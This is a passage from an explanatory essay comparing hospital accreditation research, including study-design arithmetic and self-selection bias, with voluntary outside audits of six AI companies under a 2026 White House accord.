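Research on ordinary hospital accreditation gives some idea of what to expect. In a 2018 *BMJ* study of more than four million older patients, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared accredited American hospitals with those inspected by state agencies instead. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, against 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. After surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Both groups were inspected against standards, so the study can't show what inspection itself achieves.

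A 2017 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Michael Barnett and colleagues comes closer to that. It found that patients admitted to hospital during an unannounced Joint Commission inspection had a 30-day death rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.21% for patients admitted in the weeks before and after. The gap is small, and it disappeared when the inspectors left. Staff evidently took more care while someone was watching, which suggests that inspection can help but also that inspectors don't see a normal week. For the sepsis alert, the program's log from an ordinary month would be better evidence than anything a nurse does during the visit.

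Researchers could study AI certification in the same spirit. Suppose missed alerts seriously harm three patients a year at a typical hospital, and certification cuts this by a fifth, to 2.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 + 2.4) ÷ (3 − 2.4)² ≈ 118

hospitals in each group, followed for a year. They would need more if hospitals differ for reasons other than chance, as they do. The number is manageable for an accreditor of the Joint Commission's size, provided that the hospitals all count harm in the same way.

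Self-selection is a bigger obstacle than sample size. Suppose careful hospitals harm two patients a year, careless ones harm four, and certification changes nothing. If 80% of certified hospitals are careful but only 30% of uncertified ones are, the certified hospitals average 2.4 harmed patients and the uncertified ones 3.4. Certification would appear to reduce harms by 29%, which is more than the real effect in the previous example. The Joint Commission could avoid this problem by assigning review dates to willing applicants at random and comparing the early group with those still waiting.

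### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The White House has arranged a different kind of outside check for the companies that build the most capable models. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

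The accord resembles hospital certification in that companies join by choice, each hires its own auditor, and the audits check how the company controls its work. It goes further than the healthcare commitments of 2023, which named no inspector. It also covers developers, whom the Joint Commission can't oversee.

The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules but has no common standard for judging whether those rules are good enough. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine. In the United States, the law therefore restricts the other services they may sell to a client, and a public board inspects the larger audit firms. AI auditors and hospital accreditors would be easier to trust under similar rules.

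A hospital would benefit indirectly. The maker of the sepsis alert isn't among the six companies, though it may use a model from one of them to produce the alert's written advice. An audit could help if it covered whether the model's supplier warns customers before changing it, but it wouldn't show whether the advice is right for a patient on the ward.
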